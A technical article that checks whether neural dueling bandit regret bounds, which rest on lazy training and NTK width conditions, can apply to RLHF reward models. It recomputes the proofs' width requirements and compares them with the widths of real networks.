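# Do reward models train lazily? Neural bandit width and weight conditions against measurements of fine-tuning

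## Reward models, preference bandits and lazy training

A reward model is a neural network that scores text. Developers of AI chatbots train one on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its results depend heavily on the scores, so a theorem on how wrong a reward model can be would be useful.

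In bandit problems, a learner has to choose among options while still finding out how good they are. Bandit theorists have proved error bounds for algorithms that fit a neural network to pairwise preferences. The proofs rely mainly on lazy training, in which a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. These bounds were not proved for reward models. Nobody designs reward models to train lazily, so whether the bounds apply to them depends on how they train in practice.

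### The reward model

A reward model is usually built from a transformer language model already trained to predict text. The language model's last layer turns an internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next word. The developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt followed by a response. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method for adapting a pretrained model to classification, which is to add a new linear layer on top and update all the weights together. A reward model has the same construction with one output.

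Human data enter through the Bradley-Terry model, which bandit papers call the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

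Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is about 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

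At this stage the reward model only has to predict preference labels. Tuning the language model against the reward comes later, as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) describes.

### The neural dueling bandit

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai et al., 2024) studies a learner that plays T rounds. In each round, the learner receives a context and a finite set of options, picks two options, and sees which one wins. For a language model, the context would be a prompt and the options would be candidate responses. The winner is random, with probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model for an unknown reward function r*. Earlier work on the problem assumed that r* was linear. Verma and colleagues drop that assumption and estimate r* with a fully connected network.

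Before each round the learner fits the network f, with weights θ, to all the comparisons so far by minimising

L(θ) = −(1/m) Σ log σ(f(winner; θ) − f(loser; θ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here m is the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) and λ is the regularization strength. The first term is the reward-model loss, up to scale. The second term penalises the weights' squared distance from their random initial values, θ₀. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no such term.

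The learner then picks the highest-scoring option as its first. To pick the second, it adds an uncertainty bonus to each score. The bonus is large when an option differs from the first in ways that past comparisons have not covered. A variant of the algorithm draws a random score for each option, with a spread equal to that uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest draw.

Regret measures the reward lost because the learner starts without r*. If the best option in a round is worth 0.9 and the learner picks options worth 0.6 and 0.2, its average regret for the round is 0.9 − (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. Weak regret counts only the better pick, so it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Cumulative regret is the sum over all T rounds, and the usual aim is to prove that it grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

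### The first-order expansion

Write f(x; θ) for the output of any network on input x. As long as the weights stay near θ₀, elementary calculus gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. These entries, the tangent features of x, depend on the input and the starting weights, and training does not change them. The right-hand side is therefore linear in θ. It can still be a very complicated function of x, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out for wide networks in general in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*.

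A network with two weights illustrates the expansion's error. Let f = a·b·x, with x = 1 and initial weights a = b = 1, so the output is 1 and the tangent features are (1, 1). If both weights move from 1 to 1.1, the output becomes 1.21, while the expansion gives 1.20. If both move from 1 to 2, the output becomes 4, while the expansion gives 3. The second move is ten times as long as the first, and its error is a hundred times as large. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) state the general rule that the error is at most the squared distance from θ₀ times the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move.

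The inner product of two inputs' tangent features is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩

If a small gradient descent step on x′ raises the score of x′, the score of x changes in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that although it varies during the training of a finite network, in the limit of infinite width it converges to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. The formula requires neither infinite width nor random initialization, so it can also be computed for a finite network at its pretrained weights, which gives an "empirical" NTK.

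Under the expansion, the reward gap between two options is a known starting gap plus ⟨∇f(x₁; θ₀) − ∇f(x₂; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩. With this gap inside the logistic function, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes ordinary logistic regression, where the input is the difference of tangent features and the unknown coefficients are θ − θ₀. The loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Standard statistical methods also give a confidence region for the coefficients, and that region gives a margin of error for every reward gap, which the bandit algorithm uses as its uncertainty bonus.

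The preference version was modeled on an earlier algorithm for single options with numerical rewards, which shows how heavily the regret bounds rely on the linear model. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, proved a regret bound for a full network. They also described a variant that never trains the network and fits only its first-order expansion, using least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The two have comparable regret bounds, though Zhou and colleagues expected the full network to do better in practice. Bounds of this kind don't reflect any benefit a real network gets from changing its features.

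### Small error, fixed features and small movement

The term "lazy training" comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They imagined two training runs from the same start, one with the real network and one with its linear expansion, and called training lazy when the two runs stay close until the end. For measurements on an actual network it is more convenient to split the idea into two properties, as Malladi and colleagues do:

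- **Small linearization error.** The output of the trained network is close to the first-order expansion around θ₀, evaluated at the same trained weights.
- **Fixed features.** The gradient of the output is nearly the same after training as before: ∇f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀).

Malladi and colleagues state the first property slightly differently, requiring each training step to change the output by about the amount predicted from the gradient at that step. Any smooth network meets this requirement if the steps are short enough, so their version relies mostly on the requirement that features stay fixed. The bandit proofs use a more demanding version, which measures the error all the way from θ₀.

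A network's linearization can be accurate even when its gradient features change during training. In the network a·b·x, raising a from 1 to 2 with b fixed doubles both the output and its linear expansion, so the linearization error is exactly zero. But the gradient with respect to b also doubles, so the features are not fixed. The same thing happens in a large network when training changes only the last layer, since the network and its linearization are then identical, as Lee and colleagues note. If the gradient does stay fixed everywhere on the straight line from θ₀ to the trained weights, the linearization is exact, because its error is the accumulated change in the gradient along that line.

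How far the weights move is a different quantity from laziness, though people often confuse the two, partly because the early proofs established both at once. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that this is a mistake, because the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and a linear model stays linear however far the weights move. Laziness depends on the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, multiplied by the squared distance. In the wide networks of the standard theory, the curvature shrinks towards zero but the distance does not, because a network with a bounded gradient has to move its weights some minimum distance to change its output by a given amount, however many weights it has.

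Small weight changes also don't guarantee lazy training. Liu and colleagues applied a nonlinear function to the output of a wide network and showed that the network's kernel then changes during training, even though each weight may barely move. This counterexample doesn't apply to reward models, because their output layer is linear and the logistic function is part of the loss. But a narrow layer in the middle of a network has a similar effect, even when that layer is linear.

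Whether a weight change is small also depends on how it is measured. If a million weights each change by 0.001, each change looks negligible, but the Euclidean distance is 1. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) makes this point with matrices. Under the scaling it recommends, a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights would start with a typical entry of around 0.01 and change by around 0.0001. The relative weight change, the norm of the update divided by the norm of the starting weights, is then about one per cent. But the starting matrix spreads its strength over thousands of directions, while the update concentrates on very few, often those of the layer's inputs. Along those directions the update can be as strong as the original matrix and change the layer's features substantially, so training that moves the weights by only one per cent may not be lazy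 at all.

A network can also train lazily without being very wide. For training with squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a sufficient condition: the distance from the initial outputs to the targets, times the curvature, divided by the squared size of the gradient, should be far below one. Very wide networks satisfy it because their curvature is low. A network of ordinary width could satisfy it by starting close to the outputs it needs, which is conceivable for a pretrained model. So a reward model that fails the bandit theorists' width conditions may still be lazy, and only direct tests can show whether it is.

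### The claim that the bandit bound covers reward models

Verma and colleagues do not confine their result to bandits. Their central theorem bounds the error in the estimated reward gap between any two options x and x′. With high probability,

|[r*(x) − r*(x′)] − [f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ)]| ≤ ν·s(x, x′) + 2ε

The factor s(x, x′) is the uncertainty that logistic regression on tangent features assigns to the pair, given the comparisons so far, and the multiplier ν sets the confidence level. The term ε bounds the linearization error of a single score. In the proof, ε is small because the network is wide. If ε is large, the inequality still holds but is too loose to be useful, since the rewards lie between −1 and 1.

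In an appendix on RLHF, Verma and colleagues present this inequality as "a theoretical guarantee on the quality of the learned reward model" and suggest that it could be used to evaluate reward models. Applying it to RLHF is plausible because RLHF makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption and fits its reward model with almost the same loss. The inequality also bounds differences in reward, and a reward model learns only from such differences.

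Verma and colleagues describe the reward model in RLHF as a network that takes a pretrained language model's embedding as input. In that description, the language model only supplies inputs, so the part that learns could be a wide, randomly initialised, fully connected network like the one in the theorem. When a developer fine-tunes the transformer itself, the part that learns has a different architecture and starts from pretrained weights. Malladi and colleagues argue that standard NTK analyses do not carry over directly to fine-tuning, because the starting weights are pretrained rather than random, and because language models are often trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, while the usual kernel describes plain gradient descent.

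Later work has extended the claim further than the proof. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fully connected network and the same loss, and lists the alignment of language models among its applications. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to a language model that acts as its own reward model. The reward is based on how much more probable a response is under this model than under a reference model. *ActiveDPO* uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to send to human annotators. It drops the scaling by width because a language model has no single well-defined width.

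Lin and colleagues argue in their main text that the conclusions extend to transformers. In the appendix, however, they rely on an existing result that the kernel of a transformer stays constant in the infinite-width limit, concede that a second part of the argument has no general proof for transformers, and leave the formal extension to future work. They also count the strong performance of their selection method as support for the assumptions. This is weak evidence for laziness, because the method favours pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs already chosen, and a more varied set of comparisons could help a network whether or not it behaves linearly.

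## How the regret proof uses a weight radius and a network width

Verma and colleagues bound ε, the linearization error of a single score, in terms of the width m, the regularization strength λ and the horizon T, rather than measuring it. Their proof first expresses the true reward as a linear function of the tangent features. It then shows that the weights stay within a certain radius during training, that the network is nearly linear inside that radius, and that a large enough width keeps the remaining errors below a constant. The calculation also involves the depth L (the number of layers), the number K of options in each round, and the probability δ that the guarantee fails.

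Most of the proof techniques come from NeuralUCB, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm for numerical rewards, and from *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020), which samples reward estimates at random instead of adding an uncertainty bonus as NeuralUCB does.

### Writing the true reward as a linear function

The proof assumes little about the true reward r* beyond its lying between −1 and 1. The tangent features can still express it exactly on the inputs that matter. Over T rounds with K options each, the learner meets TK inputs, so the task is to find weights θ_r that solve TK linear equations:

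r*(x_i) = ⟨∇f(x_i; θ₀), θ_r − θ₀⟩ for i = 1, …, TK

A wide network has far more weights than there are equations. A solution therefore exists whenever the TK tangent-feature vectors are linearly independent.

To guarantee independence, the proof starts from the matrix H, which holds the infinite-width tangent kernel between every pair of inputs, and assumes that its smallest eigenvalue is at least some λ₀ > 0. It then needs the finite network's kernel, divided by m, to be close to H. Zhou and colleagues borrow a result that puts each entry within a distance a of its limit once m is at least about L^6/a^4. The matrix has (TK)² entries, so its total error, measured as a Euclidean norm, is at most TK·a. Choosing a = λ₀/(2TK) keeps this below half the smallest eigenvalue, and the finite kernel stays invertible. Putting that value of a into L^6/a^4 gives the first width condition, where C is an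 unspecified constant:

m ≥ C·T^4·K^4·L^6·log(T²K²L/δ)/λ₀^4

The same condition appears unchanged in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026).

The shortest solution θ_r lies close to the initial weights θ₀, with √m·‖θ_r − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2hᵀH⁻¹h) ≤ B, where h lists the TK true rewards. Verma and colleagues treat B as a constant, but the assumptions so far guarantee only B ≤ √(2TK/λ₀), which grows with T. Zhou and colleagues show that B stays bounded if the reward function has a bounded norm in the tangent kernel's function space. Roughly, the reward must be simple as measured by that norm. They also stress that the weights θ_r are not a ground truth and are used only in the analysis. A different set of inputs would generally give different weights.

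The regret bound for neural Thompson sampling also guarantees nothing if the eigenvalue λ₀ stays constant as T grows. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves that the bound then grows at least linearly in T, whatever the rewards and inputs, and regret cannot grow faster than linearly anyway. The bound grows this way because of the effective dimension d̃, which measures how many independent directions the tangent features occupy. If every eigenvalue of H is at least a fixed constant, new inputs keep adding directions and d̃ grows in proportion to T.

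The dueling bound has the same problem. Its effective dimension is

d̃ = log det(I + κH′/λ)

where H′ collects the differences in tangent features between all pairs of options in all rounds, and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps. Verma and colleagues need d̃ to grow more slowly than √T. With K and λ fixed, however, d̃ is at least of order T·λ₀, so λ₀ has to fall faster than 1/√T. Setting λ₀ = 1/√T already turns the factor T^4/λ₀^4 into T^6.

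### The weight radius

Let θ_t be the weights that the learner has fitted by the start of round t, using t − 1 comparisons. The learner minimises the loss, so the loss at θ_t cannot exceed the loss at θ₀. At θ₀ the penalty is zero. Every output is zero too, so each comparison contributes ln 2. The penalty at θ_t is at most the whole loss there, which gives

(λ/2)‖θ_t − θ₀‖² ≤ loss(θ_t) ≤ loss(θ₀) = (t − 1)·ln 2/m < t/m

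and therefore

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ √(2t/(mλ)) ≤ 2√(t/(mλ))

The last expression is the weight radius, τ.

With 10,000 comparisons, a width of 10,000 and λ = 1, the radius is 2. Under the initialization in these proofs, a square weight matrix of that width starts with a norm of about √(2m), or 141, so an update of norm 2 to that matrix alone would change it by about 1.4 per cent. Like the one per cent change discussed earlier, this may not be negligible, because the matrix stretches any input by a factor of at most about 2.8 and the update may act along a single direction. The radius has to be well below 1 to be much evidence of laziness.

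The network outputs zero at the start because it consists of two copies of a smaller random network, identical except that their output weights have opposite signs. Both copies receive the same input, so their outputs cancel, but their gradients do not. The argument for the radius doesn't strictly require this construction. If the average loss per comparison at the start is ℓ₀, the same argument gives a radius of √(2tℓ₀/(mλ)), which would be nearly as small for a pretrained model with a moderate starting loss.

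The penalty, by contrast, is necessary. If a network can rank every training pair correctly, the plain Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, so the loss does not limit how far the weights move. Ordinary reward-model training uses the plain loss, so this argument does not give it a weight radius. The argument does not depend on the architecture or on random starting weights, so with the penalty added it would also cover a pretrained transformer.

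The factor 1/√m in the radius also comes from the penalty. Multiplying the loss by m leaves its minimiser unchanged and turns it into the usual sum over comparisons plus (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². At fixed λ, the penalty for moving the weights a given distance therefore grows in proportion to the network's width. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues replace this term with λ‖θ‖², which has no factor m and pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards θ₀. Those experiments, on networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, therefore do not test the radius.

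### Gradient change and linearization error inside the radius

For a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, two borrowed results hold with high probability at every point within τ of θ₀:

gradient change ≤ C·τ^(1/3)·L^(7/2)·√(m log m)

linearization error ≤ C·τ^(4/3)·L³·√(m log m)

The first relies on a 2019 theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, and the second relies on a lemma from *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

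For a smooth network, the linearization error would grow as τ². The power is lower here because the ReLU activation outputs max(z, 0), so a unit's gradient jumps when z changes sign. Moving the weights by τ can flip the sign of z in a share of the units of order τ^(2/3), and the norm of the gradient change grows as the square root of that share, or τ^(1/3). The linearization error accumulates this change over a distance τ, which gives τ^(4/3), so the bound allows a ReLU network a larger error than a smooth one when τ is small.

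Both results require τ to be small, below roughly L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2) for the linearization error. Substituting the radius for τ shows that m must exceed T/λ by a factor that depends on L and log m, so a width roughly proportional to the number of comparisons is enough to use these results. Making the errors negligible requires the far larger widths below.

Substituting τ = 2√(t/(mλ)) gives

gradient change ≤ C·m^(1/3)·(t/λ)^(1/6)·L^(7/2)·√(log m)

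ε ≤ C·m^(−1/6)·(t/λ)^(2/3)·L³·√(log m)

The gradient change grows with m, but the bound on the gradient itself is of order √(mL), so the change relative to that bound shrinks as m^(−1/6). Both properties of lazy training, fixed features and a small linearization error, therefore hold in the limit of large width. Convergence is slow, since halving the bound on ε requires a network 64 times as wide.

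The substitution gives t/λ a power of 1/6 in the gradient change and 2/3 in the linearization error, but Verma and colleagues print 1/3 and 4/3. They apply the radius's square root to m but not to t/λ. Zhou and colleagues make the same substitution in their linearization bound and obtain 2/3. When t is at least λ, the printed bounds are looser than necessary but still true, so the theorem still holds, but with stricter width conditions than it needs.

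Verma and colleagues also omit a factor of √m from their definition of the network. Zhou and colleagues multiply the network's output by this factor, and the borrowed results apply to that version. Taken literally, the definition without the factor would give gradients of order √L instead of √(mL). Moving the weights by B/√m could then change a score by at most about B√(L/m). This bound vanishes as the network widens, so no θ_r at that distance could reproduce the rewards. Later lines of the proof by Verma and colleagues use gradients of order √(mL), so the factor is probably missing only from the definition.

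### From small errors to width conditions

The confidence region for logistic regression rests on the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the minimum. For the neural network, that fact reads

(1/m) Σ (σ(score gap) − y)·(gradient gap at θ_t) + λ(θ_t − θ₀) = 0

The sum runs over past comparisons, each gap is the difference between the two options, and y is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. In a linear model, the tangent features at θ₀ would replace the gradients at θ_t, and the linear predictions would replace the network's scores. Verma and colleagues make both replacements and bound the error each one introduces.

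Replacing the gradients costs at most twice the gradient change for each comparison, divided by m. Replacing the scores changes each predicted probability by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest slope of the logistic function, 1/4. This change multiplies a gradient gap of order √(mL), again divided by m. Adding up t comparisons and converting to the units of the confidence region, which brings in a factor √(m/(κλ)), gives two errors. With the printed powers and without constants, they are

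gradient error: m^(−1/6)·T^(4/3)·L^(7/2)·√(log m)/(κ^(1/2)·λ^(5/6))

score error: M·m^(−1/6)·T^(7/3)·L^(7/2)·√(log m)/(κ^(1/2)·λ^(11/6))

The proof later adds up the linearization error over all rounds, which gives a regret error of 6Tε. This error is of order m^(−1/6)·T^(7/3)·L³·√(log m)/λ^(4/3).

The proof requires the gradient and score errors together to be at most 1, and the regret error to be at most 1. All three errors fall as m^(−1/6), so solving for m raises every other factor to the sixth power. T^(4/3) becomes T^8, and T^(7/3) becomes T^14. With the powers of t/λ that follow from the radius, the errors instead contain T^(7/6), T^(5/3) and T^(5/3), which become T^7, T^10 and T^10.

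| What the condition controls | Condition in the paper | With recomputed powers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear expression of the reward | m ≥ C·T^4·K^4·L^6·log(T²K²L/δ)/λ₀^4 | unchanged |
| Gradient error | m/(log m)³ ≥ C·T^8·L^21/(κ³λ^5) | T^7·L^21/(κ³λ^4) |
| Score error | m/(log m)³ ≥ C·T^14·L^21·M^6/(κ³λ^11) | T^10·L^21·M^6/(κ³λ^7) |
| Regret error | m/(log m)³ ≥ C·T^14·L^18/λ^8 | T^10·L^18/λ^4 |

All four conditions have to hold at once. At fixed λ and λ₀ the largest power decides, T^14 as printed or T^10 as recomputed.

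Less than half of the recomputed exponent comes from the nonlinearity of a single score. Keeping ε itself below a constant would require a width of order T^4 at fixed λ and depth. The other six powers of T appear because the proof sums worst-case errors over T rounds or comparisons and allows for no cancellation among them. The sum adds one factor of T to the error, which raises the required width by a factor of T^6.

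Under these conditions, the bound on cumulative regret is

R_T ≤ (3/2)·(β + B√(λ/κ) + 1)·√(2c₀Td̃) + 1

Here β = √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ))/κ accounts for the randomness of the preferences, and c₀ is a constant that bounds the distance between the scaled tangent features of two options. The "+1" inside the brackets absorbs the gradient and score errors, and the final "+1" absorbs the regret error. Once the network meets the width requirement, the stated bound does not depend on the width m.

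The assumption defines the slope κ only for gaps between true rewards. True rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, where the logistic function has a slope of about 0.105. But the proof also applies κ to values between the true gap and the gap the fitted linear model predicts, which can exceed 2. At a gap of 5, the slope is about 0.0066, sixteen times smaller. Because the gradient and score conditions contain 1/κ³, the required width would then rise by a factor of about 4,000. The regret bound is less sensitive to κ, and *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) later reduced its leading dependence from 1/κ to 1/√κ.

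### The corresponding widths for NeuralUCB

Zhou and colleagues' conditions for NeuralUCB look milder. Up to logarithmic factors, expressing the reward linearly requires the same width as before, T^4·K^4·L^6/λ₀^4. Keeping the weights inside the radius requires T^7·L^21/λ^7, and controlling the effective dimension requires T^6·K^6·L^6, again up to logarithmic factors.

The T^7 condition comes from analysing the training procedure. NeuralUCB runs a finite number of gradient descent steps on a squared-error loss, and its proof does not assume that they reach a minimum. Zhou and colleagues compare this run with a second run that trains the linearized network from the same starting weights. The linearized run stays within √(t/(mλ)) of the starting weights, which is half the radius, so the actual run stays within the full radius if the two runs differ by at most the same amount. Bounding this difference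 using the gradient change and the linearization error gives a required width of about (T/λ)^7·L^21 when T is much larger than λ.

The T^6·K^6 condition arises because NeuralUCB defines its effective dimension through the infinite-width matrix H. Replacing the finite-width kernel with H inside a log-determinant requires the error in each entry to be at most about (TK)^(−3/2). The required width grows as the inverse fourth power of that error, which gives (TK)^6. Verma and colleagues avoid this condition by defining the effective dimension d̃ from the finite network's gradients.

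These stated conditions do not suffice for the regret theorem, however. The theorem asks only that m exceed some unspecified polynomial, and the last inequality in its proof holds "for sufficiently large m". Solving that inequality shows how large. Two leftover terms dominate at constant λ:

- The linearization error summed over rounds contains T^(8/3)·m^(−1/6), which requires a width of order T^16·L^18/λ^4.
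- The distance between the network's fitted weights and those of the linear regression contributes T^(19/6)·m^(−1/6), which requires T^19·L^27/λ^13.

Algebra errors inflate both figures. In the linearization term, the lemma for the error in a single round has T^(5/3), but its proof gives t^(2/3). The extra factor of T comes from summing over rounds, which the main proof does again. Counting T once lowers T^16 to T^10·L^18/λ^4, the same as the recomputed regret condition for the dueling bandit.

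Substituting the radius into the distance between the two fits gives (t/λ)^(7/6), where the paper has (t/λ)^(5/3). Correcting this lowers T^19 to T^16. Another step multiplies a distance by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix when the square root of that eigenvalue would be enough. Fixing that as well would leave about T^13. The dueling proof has no counterpart to this term because it starts from the zero-gradient equation, but it assumes that training ends exactly at a stationary point, which a finite number of gradient descent steps does not guarantee.

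Each of these widths is a sufficient condition, and none of the proofs shows that a narrower network must fail. Zhou and colleagues call their width bound "likely not tight", and in their experiments, networks of width 20 and 100 outperformed linear methods on nearly all tasks. Later proofs lower the exponents considerably.

### What a larger λ buys and what it costs

A narrower network could meet most of the conditions if λ were larger. Raising λ shrinks the radius in proportion to 1/√λ and the bound on ε in proportion to λ^(−2/3). With the recomputed powers, setting λ = √T lowers the gradient, score and regret conditions to T^5, T^6.5 and T^8, and setting λ = T lowers them to T^3, T^3 and T^6. The printed powers give the same values at λ = T, because they differ from the recomputed ones only in the power of T/λ, which equals 1 there. The condition for expressing the reward linearly does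 not contain λ, so it does not change.

A larger λ increases the term B√(λ/κ), which multiplies √(Td̃) in the regret bound. For fixed B and d̃, this part of the bound grows as √T when λ is constant, as T^(3/4) when λ = √T, and as T when λ = T, which makes the bound useless. A larger λ also reduces d̃, but when λ = T, d̃ stays above a positive constant as long as the options' tangent features keep differing by a typical amount, so the bound still grows at least as fast as T.

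This is because the penalty pulls the fitted weights back to θ₀, where every option scores zero. The weights θ_r that express the true reward may lie as far as B/√m from θ₀. Once λ exceeds 4T/B², the radius is smaller than this distance, so training may be unable to reach them. A heavy penalty can thus make a network of modest width behave linearly but also stop it from learning the reward. The regret theorem requires the network to stay linear and still fit the data, and with a moderate λ only a large enough width can ensure both.

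### The assumptions behind the proof

Some assumptions are mainly for convenience. Each input must have length 1, and the second half of its entries must repeat the first half, which anyone can arrange by copying the input and rescaling it. The bound on the reward only fixes a scale. Three others carry much more of the proof:

- The starting weights are Gaussian. Randomness guarantees that the finite kernel is close to H and that few ReLU units switch as the weights move. Pretrained weights are not a random draw of this kind. For a pretrained network one could compute the empirical tangent kernel and check directly that it is invertible, which would replace the first guarantee. The bound on the linearization error has no such substitute, so the error itself has to be measured.

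- The network is fully connected, with ReLU activations and the same width in every hidden layer. The powers of L and the exponents 1/3 and 4/3 belong to this architecture. A transformer also contains attention and normalisation layers, and it has no single width to serve as m.

- The smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀ > 0. Zhou and colleagues call this mild, because it holds whenever no two inputs are parallel. Preference data can strain it all the same. If the same prompt and response appear twice, H is singular and λ₀ is zero, although counting each distinct input once would repair the argument. Two responses that differ by a few words may give nearly parallel inputs and a very small λ₀. Since the width condition contains λ₀^4 in the denominator, an eigenvalue ten times smaller demands a network 10,000 times wider.

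## The width conditions in numbers, and proofs that weaken them

This example uses a learner that receives 10,000 comparisons (T = 10,000), with two options per round (K = 2). Its network has three weight matrices (L = 3), the regularization strength λ is 1, and the guarantee is allowed a 5 per cent chance of failing. With rewards between −1 and 1, the smallest slope κ of the logistic function is 0.105. The proof leaves some quantities unspecified, including the constant C and the eigenvalue λ₀. If these are all set to 1, the conditions of Verma and colleagues require the following widths, to one significant figure.

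| What the condition controls | Width with printed powers | Width with recomputed powers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear expression of the reward | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Gradient error | 1 × 10^51 | 1 × 10^47 |
| Score error | 1 × 10^72 | 5 × 10^55 |
| Regret error | 2 × 10^71 | 8 × 10^54 |

The network has to meet all four conditions, so each hidden layer needs about 10^72 units, or 5 × 10^55 with the recomputed powers. Both numbers exceed the number of atoms in the Earth, which is roughly 10^50. Meta's open Llama 3.1 language models, which developers have often turned into reward models, have a hidden size of 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version and 16,384 in the 405-billion-parameter version.

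Most of the 10^72 comes from the horizon, since T^14 is 10^56. The depth factor, L^21, is about 10^10, and (log m)³ is 5 × 10^6. The terms for the logistic function, M^6/κ³, come to 0.2. Ten times as many comparisons would multiply the width by at least 10^10.

The choice of λ₀ matters much less. With the recomputed powers, the condition for expressing the reward linearly is the strictest only if λ₀ is below about 3 × 10^−9. Even raising λ to T, which makes the regret bound useless, leaves a required width of about 3 × 10^38.

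These figures are rough because nobody has worked out C, but with the recomputed powers, C would have to be about 3 × 10^−49 for a width of 4,096 to suffice. Even for a single comparison (T = 1), with C = 1, the score condition requires about 7 × 10^13 units, far more than 4,096, because of the factor L^21.

A reward model doesn't need every part of the regret proof, so a fairer test might require only that the linearization error ε of a single score stay below 1. That takes a width of about 10^30. An error of 1 is still half the range of the rewards, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a width a million times larger.

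### What the guarantee is worth at infinite width

Suppose the network were wide enough for all the errors from nonlinearity to vanish. The simplest kernel matrix with λ₀ = 1 is the identity, for which the tangent features of all 20,000 inputs are orthogonal to one another. The effective dimension d̃ is then about 1,900. With B = 1, the regret bound is about 5.5 million, although the regret cannot exceed 20,000 because each round adds at most 2. For a pair of options already in the data, the bound on the error in the reward gap is about 175, although the gap itself is at most 2.

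The bound improves if many comparisons share the same directions in tangent-feature space. Suppose the differences between options lie along ten perpendicular unit vectors, each compared 1,000 times. The error bound for each difference is then 2.3, which is still no better than guessing that the gap is zero. With a single direction compared 10,000 times, the bound falls to 0.38. The kernel matrix is singular in both cases, so one would have to assume that the reward is linear in the features rather than derive this from the width.

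Width is therefore not the only obstacle. Even for a reward model that trained perfectly lazily, this inequality would give a useful error margin only if the model's comparisons varied along very few directions.

### The weight radius at ordinary widths

Unlike the width conditions, the weight radius gives a modest number for real networks. At a width of 4,096, the radius 2√(T/(mλ)) is 3.1. Under the initialization that Zhou and colleagues describe, almost all of the starting norm of a network with L = 3 sits in its one square matrix, and that norm is about √(2m), or 91. The largest relative weight change is therefore

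√(2T/λ)/m = 141/4,096 ≈ 3.5 per cent

The proof rounds the factor ln 2 up to 1 and √2 up to 2. Keeping the exact values lowers this to 2 per cent. The relative change falls as 1/m, because widening the network both shrinks the radius and increases the starting norm. At the required width of 5 × 10^55, it is about 3 × 10^−54.

A network of width 4,096 that moves by no more than 3.5 per cent satisfies the lemma on the radius, but the theorem still doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires the network to be nearly linear inside the radius, and the borrowed linearization bound applies only to radii below about L^(−6)(log m)^(−3/2). At a width of 4,096 this limit is 0.00006, and the actual radius is about 55,000 times the limit. The radius drops below the limit only when the width reaches about 10^15.

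Putting the radius of 3.1 into the linearization bound anyway gives a maximum error of about 23,000 for a score that should lie between −1 and 1. A small weight change in a fine-tuned reward model therefore cannot by itself make up for the missing width. The true error may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst point within the radius and training may end at a much better one.

### The networks in the bandit experiments

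Bandit researchers do not try to meet the conditions in their own experiments. Zhou and colleagues ran NeuralUCB at width 20 for 10,000 rounds on synthetic data and at width 100 for 15,000 rounds on real data. They say in a footnote that they chose a width "relatively large, but not as large as theory suggests".

The first step of the proof fails in the synthetic experiment because the network has too few weights. It has 420, so each input has 420 tangent features. Four options in each of 10,000 rounds make 40,000 inputs, and 420 coefficients cannot in general fit 40,000 arbitrary rewards. The radius does not help either, because at λ = 1 it is about 45, while the starting weight vector has a norm of about 6.5.

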